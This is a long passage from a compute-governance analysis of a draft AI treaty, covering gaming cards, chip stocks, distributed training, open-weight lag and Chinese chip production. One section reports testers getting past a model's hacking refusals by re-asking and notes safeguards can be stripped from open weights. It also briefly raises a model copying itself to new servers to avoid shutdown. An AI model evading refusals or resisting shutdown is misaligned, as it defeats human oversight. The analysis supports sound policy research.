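Lower prices would still bring more people near the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, the same computing speed will cost about $68,000 in 2030. Enough gaming cards to match that speed already cost close to that amount.

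### A gaming card and an H100

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card released in January 2025, does the same kind of arithmetic as an H100. The H100's speed, memory size and price below come from Scher and colleagues and Epoch AI. The other figures come from Nvidia's specifications and launch price.

| | H100 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 210 to 419 trillion FLOP/s | 21% to 42% |
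| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | 40% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 53% |
| Fastest link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 14% |
| Price | About $26,000 | $1,999 | 8% |

The card reaches the higher speed only when it adds up results at lower precision than training normally uses. Even at the lower speed, it does nearly three times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. However, shops have often charged more than the launch price, and a large set of cards needs many host computers.

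Memory is the first obstacle to training on such cards. A common training set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, the correction to it, and running averages that guide later corrections. An RTX 5090 therefore has room for about two billion parameters and an H100 for about five billion, before counting any intermediate results. Training Qwen2.5-72B, the older of the two Alibaba models that Scher compared, would need at least 36 RTX 5090s or 15 H100s.

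Splitting a model this way is routine, so small memory alone doesn't rule out a large run. But the more pieces a model is split into, the more data the chips have to exchange, and data exchange is the gaming card's weakest point. H100s in a server exchange data over dedicated links at 900 GB/s. The RTX 5090 has no such links, so it has to send data through the host computer's ordinary expansion slot. Slow links are therefore the main obstacle to large training runs on gaming cards, and small memory makes the problem worse. Neither matters much for running a finished model of moderate size.

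### Do gaming cards count as AI chips?

Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft covers hardware not designed for AI that people can effectively repurpose for it. It leaves the exact definition to an annex and sets the limit for a cluster at sixteen H100-equivalents of total speed or 1,280 GB of total memory, whichever comes first.

By that measure, 38 RTX 5090s at their higher rated speed come to about sixteen H100-equivalents. Forty of them have 1,280 GB of memory and would cost less than $80,000 at the launch price, about a sixth of the price of sixteen H100s. A small business or a determined enthusiast could afford to cross the limit, though Scher and colleagues are right that nobody would do so by accident with a few old gaming consoles. The draft also asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above one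 H100-equivalent, and one gaming card falls below that.

Other researchers want to keep consumer hardware out of an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. To verify how someone uses tens of AI chips, inspectors would therefore also have to check that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. For this reason, the paper covers only "large-scale" computing, which it deliberately doesn't define with an exact number, and treats the RTX 5090 as an edge case.

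*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns security devices built into AI chips, goes further and argues that an agreement could probably exempt consumer cards. Someone who bought a large share of them would attract attention, and there are probably too few for a stockpile to compete with the big data centres. Malicious actors could still get small amounts of computing power for running or adjusting models. But recalling cards people already own would be impractical, and the harm to trade and access from restricting new ones would probably outweigh the gain in safety.

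The disagreement is about how much compute a dangerous training run needs. To match 10,000 H100s, a buyer would need at least 24,000 gaming cards, which would cost around $48 million and be hard to buy quietly. Only 38 cards are needed to match 16 H100s. Exempting gaming cards is reasonable while a dangerous run takes 10,000 H100s, but it would leave a large gap in the limits if better algorithms cut the requirement to 16. By then people would own many more cards, and recalling them would be even harder.

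### Who holds the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because owners need months to install new hardware. An earlier count of 15.7 million, in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), covered only chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

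The stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported in November 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant. Deliveries of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of what all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

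In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. That may be slightly low. If the stock grows 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, it will reach about 50 million by the end of 2026 and 125 million by the end of 2027.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI). In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Google alone had about a quarter and Chinese companies together had just over 5%. A later analysis of customs and production records found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two Chinese figures differ partly because the first counts chips by owner and the second by destination.

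Owners often rent their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the compute they use. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's total compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and other work. Its owners could use much of it to train language models, so watching only the leading laboratories would miss a lot of capacity.

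Concentrated ownership makes most chips easy to find, but the danger depends on how many chips inspectors miss. The share held outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29% in under two years, but the amount more than doubled because the total grew so fast. At the end of 2025, these other owners held about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Some of that belongs to well-known companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's stock to unnamed "other" customers and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total.

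Researchers estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips into China in 2024, though the number is very uncertain. That would be at most about half a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. But 100,000 H100s working together at half their peak speed could do nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than the largest training run known in mid-2026, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the same fraction of chips goes missing while the total stock grows 2.5× a year, the number of missing chips will grow at the same rate.

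### Ageing chips

An AI chip stays as fast as it was when new until it fails, but it loses value because newer chips do the same work for less money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Many more chips will reach that age at about the same time. Quarterly spending on Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 peaked at $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to $0.6 billion by the end of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's spending and price figures imply that a little over four million H100s and H200s were sold in three years. When their owners need the electricity and floor space for newer chips, many will probably sell them to smaller cloud companies, which may later sell them to universities, start-ups or individuals. Each sale can split a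 large, conspicuous cluster into smaller ones and leave another gap in the records. If one chip in a hundred became untraceable this way, more than 40,000 would be unaccounted for.

Used AI chips such as the H100 will probably become much cheaper. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, new chips could provide an H100's speed for about $3,500 by 2030, and few people would pay more than that for a used H100. So far, though, demand has kept old chips in use. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's older data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s (Epoch AI).

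Under the draft treaty, broken, surplus and retired chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and nobody may resell or salvage parts without permission. This rule could work well for chips in declared data centres, where inspectors have a list of serial numbers. It does much less about chips that owners have already sold in lots too small to declare, so every year of delay before a treaty makes the rule less useful.

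### Why training needs fast links, and how developers avoid them

Small, scattered clusters would matter less if a large training run had to happen in one building. In ordinary training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of the same batch of text. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups average these corrections, called gradients, before starting the next batch. If one group has a slow connection, the rest have to wait.

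A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging corrections for the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 such exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Newer methods exchange data less often. With DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality. Developers can also round the changes to fewer bits, send only the largest ones, or keep training while the data is in transit.

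DiLoCo wastes compute, and the waste increases with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in a single data centre. A covert group with a few dozen sites would waste much less.

Reasoning training is easier to spread out. Most of the work is having the model attempt problems, and different computers can do that separately, even with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to train its INTELLECT-2 model this way. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

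### How large distributed runs could become

By December 2025, the largest models that developers had trained from scratch over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute in the largest frontier runs. The compute used in these distributed runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

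Epoch AI doubts that they will. Existing techniques could support much larger runs, but volunteers and small companies would struggle to find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached a speed that could deliver 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that distributed runs could grow another 50 to 5,000 times and that their fast growth could last three to six years. If they grew twentyfold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

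In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researcher Ege Erdil says that a network of ordinary computers could hardly train a frontier model, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Training across several small data centres might be possible, and large companies could do it on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run using 10 gigawatts of electricity at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A state with a few hidden buildings and its own fibre-optic cables would be closer to that setup than to a network of volunteers' computers.

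Whether distributed training threatens a compute cap depends on how close its runs come to the cap, not to the frontier. The draft treaty's cap is 10^24 FLOP, less than twice the size of the largest of those distributed runs. The biggest network active in December 2025 ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about as fast as 900 H100s at half their peak speed, and would have reached the cap in 13 days. A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves far more room, at more than 1,600 times the size of those runs.

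Distributed training could also be scaled up further. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train and used only two of the simpler ways to reduce network traffic. Epoch AI estimates that heavier compression would allow 64 times as much compute over the same connections, and that continuing to train while data is being exchanged would allow a further four times. Combining the two would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although nobody had yet tested all these methods together at that scale.

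*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Distributed training lets people combine chips they already have but doesn't give them more, so controls on making and selling chips still limit the total. For now, this makes a stronger objection cited in the paper go too far. Mueller calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would take total control of the world's computer networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because many sites may come to work together as one data centre.

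### Limiting links and memory

One response is to restrict the connections between sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The outside link would be fast enough to send a model's answers to users but too slow to exchange gradients. Inspectors could enforce this in data centres they can enter. The restriction becomes harder to enforce as training methods need to exchange less data, and Al Ramiah and colleagues consider its value increasingly doubtful because large runs can now use a hundredth of the bandwidth.

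Scher and colleagues propose the memory limit of 1,280 GB for clusters that inspectors never visit, specifically to prevent illegal distributed training. With DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model, so limiting each site's memory also limits the model's size.

A memory limit of 1,280 GB is too loose to stop a large run. At 16 bytes per parameter, it allows a model of up to 80 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-72B is smaller than that, yet training it took nearly eight times the compute that the treaty would allow. Sixty-four clusters of sixteen H100s could do the same training in about three months if separating them didn't slow the work, or in less than seven months with the slowdown that Epoch AI's figures imply. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, far below the draft's threshold of 25, each exchange of heavily compressed corrections would take about ten minutes. The project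 would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that 64 small, separate sites were working together.

Developers can also avoid the memory limit by dividing the model among the sites, so that no site has to hold all of it. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, by compressing the data that passes between the parts up to a hundredfold. The technique is less proven at large scale than DiLoCo, and a tighter memory limit would at least force a covert project to depend on it. But a limit of 320 GB, enough for a full copy of a model with only 20 billion parameters, would also apply to anyone with more than ten RTX 5090s.

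## What changes once a capable model exists and can be copied?

The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would need more than six years to train DeepSeek-V3, but they have enough memory to run the finished model. A training threshold applies only to the training run, so once outsiders can download or steal a model's weights (its parameters), the threshold no longer stops anyone with a few chips from using the model.

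### Why running a model takes so few chips

Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, and a user needs far fewer tokens than training does. For DeepSeek-V3, running takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attack on a simulated company network. Processing that many tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of its training compute.

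Memory is usually the tighter constraint, because the chips must hold all the parameters, including those the model doesn't use for a particular token. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at about 1 TB, which fits within the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB for an unmonitored cluster. Copying the weights is easier still, taking a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

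A company with millions of users still needs enormous data centres to run its model. The difference between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it matters most for a small group that wants one copy for its own use.

### How far open-weight models lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long an ability stays with the companies that first develop it. In October 2025 Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure how long open-weight models took to match the scores of closed ones. It counted scores as matching if the difference could be due to chance, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125, matched GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. From January 2023 onwards the average lag was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI reported as about three. At times there was no lag, as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until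 OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier model.

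The stricter figure fits the scores better. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found the frontier had gained since the first reasoning models. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the methods differ and the earlier interval already included four months.

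Other researchers have used narrower tests or different data. AISI tested hacking skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of such skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days until open-weight models reached earlier frontier scores.

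| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
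| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | December 2026 | 93 days for the best open-weight model |

Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed models in hacking than on general benchmarks. The hacking lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and AISI found that it had since narrowed. But the model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Its American counterpart, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

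All these comparisons probably understate how far open-weight models trail the best models in existence. Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. But an unreleased model can still be stolen, and the thief would close the whole gap immediately.

These lags also depend on competitors being free to train models. Open-weight developers catch up by training their own models, partly through distillation, and a treaty could forbid that training. Five leading open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimates. The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have blocked all five, but they are all below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

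One of the five, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, about level with Grok 4's 147. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than eighty times as much as Kimi K2.5's. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like California's, would cover a model like Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which anybody could download less than seven months after Grok 4's release.

### Last year's frontier on a gaming card

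The largest open-weight models need a small cluster, but people can run smaller ones at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how far the best model that fits on a single gaming graphics card lags behind the frontier.

It first estimated the largest model that would fit in the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. A parameter rounded to four bits takes up about 0.54 bytes, including some overhead. The text being processed takes about 7 GB at 8,000 tokens, and the supporting software takes another 2 GB, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. Models that reason at length need more memory for their text, and at 20,000 tokens only about 25 billion parameters fit.

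Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small models and another to those of frontier models, then measured the average distance between the two lines.

| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
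| LM Arena | People's preferences between two answers | 12.4 months |

The first three results overlap because the index includes the other two tests. The lag is longest where people judge the answers, which fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The lag in everyday use may therefore be closer to a year than to six months. But small models were improving faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 at the frontier.

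As of late October 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models includes no newer measurement for gaming cards, but scores on Epoch's index allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scored about 145, a level Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached eleven months earlier. A model of that size would fit on an RTX 5090 under the 2025 assumptions. The eleven-month gap is consistent with the range of 6 to 12 months, but the uncertainty is large because the 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151.

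A gaming card that can run such a model still can't practically train it. The card has room for only a twentieth as many parameters in training as it does for running a model, and speed is an even bigger problem. At half of its higher rated speed, one RTX 5090 would need well over a hundred years to perform the 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP that Scher estimated for training Qwen3-30B-A3B, which it can easily run.

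### The falling price of use

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year, so a small group can run it more often or for longer. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed benchmark score fell by between 9× and 900× a year, with a median of 50×. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score on difficult science questions at 12 cents per million tokens.

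Prices per token can mislead, because models use very different numbers of tokens. A reasoning model that charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many costs five times as much to use. Epoch AI left reasoning models out for this reason. *The Price of Progress* instead multiplies each model's prices by the tokens it used, which gives the cost of running a whole benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues then fitted the equation

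log(cost) = b0 + b1 × performance + b2 × t

where performance is the score, rescaled so that gains near 100% count for more, and t is the time in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−b2) each year.

For the models that offered the best performance for their price, costs fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on science questions and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5× to 10× a year. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7× a year, but there was too little data to be sure that costs fell at all.

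Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Those prices fell by about 4.6× a year. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves slightly more than 3× a year for better algorithms. Prices fell much faster at high levels of performance, by 31× a year for the best scores on science questions and only 1.7× for the lowest scores.

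Counting tokens can't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Epoch AI checked the cost of entire tests for six of its trends and found similar falls; the largest discrepancy was 200× against 400× a year. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that their data, which start in April 2024, miss the early years when prices may have fallen fastest. But Epoch AI's median rose to 200× a year when it left out everything before 2024. The lower range is more reliable, because Gundlach and colleagues used almost ten times as many models per benchmark, while Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four points.

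Individuals can already afford to have AI models carry out some dangerous tasks. At advertised prices, AISI's 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If the cost fell fivefold each year, the same exploit would cost about $200 after one year. Total spending may not fall, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing new models had stayed level or risen, because better models are larger and reason for longer.

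### Buying ability with longer reasoning

A developer who can't afford a larger training run can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer. The developer saves on training once, but the user pays for the extra reasoning on every task. A company with millions of customers may find this expensive, but a covert group with a few important tasks would not.

Suppose a developer trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 with a tenth of the compute and could restore the lost ability by using ten times as many tokens. A task that took 100 million tokens would then take a billion, which adds about 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The developer would have saved 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training, enough to cover the extra compute for about 45,000 such tasks. This tradeoff between training compute and tokens is invented, and the real one varies from task to task.

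Letting an existing model use more tokens can make it more capable without retraining. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length, called the time horizon, rose to 10.5 hours. The time horizon for hacking had been doubling every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, so the increase from the extra tokens equaled about ten months of progress.

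More tokens don't always help. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps.

A threshold based only on training compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger, because a model trained legally below a cap may look harmless in short tests but prove dangerous when somebody lets it work for a week. Barnett thinks this could force governments to monitor inference as well. He notes, however, that if dangerous amounts of reasoning need many chips, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

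That safeguard exists only in a regime that also controls chips, and it would catch only very heavy use. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could in theory process a billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 in about 80 minutes. Generating text is usually far less efficient than training, but even at a twentieth of that speed, processing them would take about a day.

### Why proposals try to prevent training

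As Barnett argues, controlling the use of a dangerous model is a much larger job than preventing its training. Governments would first have to supervise every cluster that could run the model, whether inspectors looked for forbidden uses or allowed only approved models. That would include any group of about thirteen H100s for a 1 TB model, or fewer if someone compresses the weights, and any computer with a good gaming card for a model of 40 billion parameters.

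Deleting the model wouldn't reassure other governments, because developers save many copies during training and spread them across many chips. Even tamper-proof records of the training run wouldn't be enough to reassure them, because somebody with access to the hardware might extract the weights from it directly, and the developer has the best access. Barnett therefore thinks that developing a dangerous model should trigger at least monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance against theft, and that even this might come too late.

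Publishing the weights removes most of the remaining controls. A company that hosts its own model can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI notes that after an open-weight release, people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Barnett considers both developing and releasing a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could still recover, with difficulty, from losing track of chips.

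He worries most about models that can automate AI research. Developers have strong reasons to build them, and their danger is less obvious than that of a model that could help make a weapon. A model that could also copy itself to new servers and get its own computing power might be extremely hard to shut down.

Preventing training has drawbacks too. AISI says open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do some kinds of safety research. It also says defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. A few months' warning can help substantially against hacking, because software companies can fix their products. It would help much less against a model that can automate AI research, because there is no comparable weakness to repair.

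## How far can older processes and new factories replace controlled chips?

Governments can control who gets AI chips only because a handful of companies can make them. A state that builds its own factories, or makes do with older manufacturing processes, could train a dangerous model without buying anything from those companies. China is the main test of whether this is possible. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them, while the Chinese government has spent heavily on replacing both.

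### The supply chain behind an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon of up to about 850 square millimetres, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply the data, and an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring, connects the two. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory.

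TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies with ASML's EUV machines and also assembles the packages. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia's HBM. A country cut off from these companies has to replace all of them, and the scarcest part limits how many chips it can finish. China is strongest in packaging, which foreign chip companies have outsourced to Chinese firms for decades.

China still relies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, nevertheless reached the 7 nm process node in 2022. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as well beyond what experts had thought possible. SMIC used multi-patterning, which splits a pattern too fine for one exposure into several coarser ones printed on top of each other. The extra steps slow production, raise costs and add chances for error.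 Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade.

### What a chip loses on an older process

Transistors on an older process are larger and use more energy, so the same work takes more silicon and electricity. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the speed, power and release price of AI chips from several generations. The table compares three of these chips, all from Nvidia, using 16-bit arithmetic. The last column comes from Nvidia's published transistor counts and die sizes.

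| Process | Nvidia chip | Energy per operation | Price per operation | Silicon for the same number of transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm class | H100 (2022) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 nm | A100 (2020) | 1.8× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 12 nm | V100 (2017) | 3.4× | 3.3× | 3.8× |
| 28 nm | No comparable chip | About 7× | About 7× | 7.4× |

The 12 nm process is closely related to 14 nm, so a 14 nm chip would probably cost a little over three times as much per operation as an H100. The energy and price figures for 28 nm are rough estimates that assume both keep rising about as fast as the amount of silicon.

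These ratios include improvements in both chip design and manufacturing, so they overstate the disadvantage of using an older process with a modern design. Huawei's 7 nm Ascend 910B came out the same year as the H100, cost the same per operation, and used 1.5 times as much energy. Prices also include the seller's profit, so they are an imperfect guide to production costs.

A less mature process also ruins more chips. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one, called the yield, is

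Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die would be only 12%. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip to two of about 400 in its 2026 chip. In the same example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. Blablová and Rahman cite reports from 2025 that put SMIC's 7 nm yields below 50% and TSMC's at 90%.

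These penalties are severe for a company competing with Nvidia, but they matter less to a state that wants to exceed a compute cap in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can start to detect a data centre when it draws about 10 megawatts. A site of that size can run some 10,000 H100s. With 28 nm chips that use seven times the energy for the same computation, it could run the equivalent of about 1,400. At half their peak speed, those chips would perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, eleven times the draft treaty's cap.

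The silicon for such a site would be easy to miss. The V100 did about half as much arithmetic per transistor as the H100, so replacing one H100 at 28 nm might take 15 large dies. If half the dies work, a standard wafer yields about 30 good ones, and the whole site would need roughly 700 wafers. A large chip factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, and many factories make 28 nm chips for cars and household electronics. A ban on advanced chips alone wouldn't stop the state from building the site, though the state would still need a suitable chip design, memory, fast links and working software.

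### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei designs China's most widely used AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing speed, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

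The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled HBM and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect it to reach 100,000 by the end of 2028.

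The next table shows Nvidia's advantage over Huawei if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Multiplying the first two rows gives the third.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing speed per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing speed produced | About 200× | About 100× |

The memory gap shrinks quickly as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as SMIC can, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist. By 2028, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

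Huawei can also make AI chips without HBM. Half of the chips it will make in 2026 are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses cheaper, slower memory of a kind CXMT already mass-produces. Together, these 750,000 chips equal about 380,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. Each has only half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 2025 chip, and Huawei designed them for the first stage of inference, when the model reads its input. Training on them would be inefficient, but the HBM shortage wouldn't prevent it.

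For the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre. Huawei's first stacked phone chip, in 2026, reportedly has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. The first stacked Ascend should follow in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

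Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they give off far more heat and because both dies in a stack have to work, which is less likely with larger dies. In the example above, two phone dies would both work about half the time, but two 800-square-millimetre dies would both work only about 1% of the time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser dies by 2028 and doubts that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

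Forecasts of Huawei's output have been poor. In 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 as a middle estimate for Huawei and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000. Foreign parts explain much of the difference, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia on any of these figures. But a treaty based on the lowest estimate would have left out hundreds of thousands of chips.

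### A data centre full of Huawei chips

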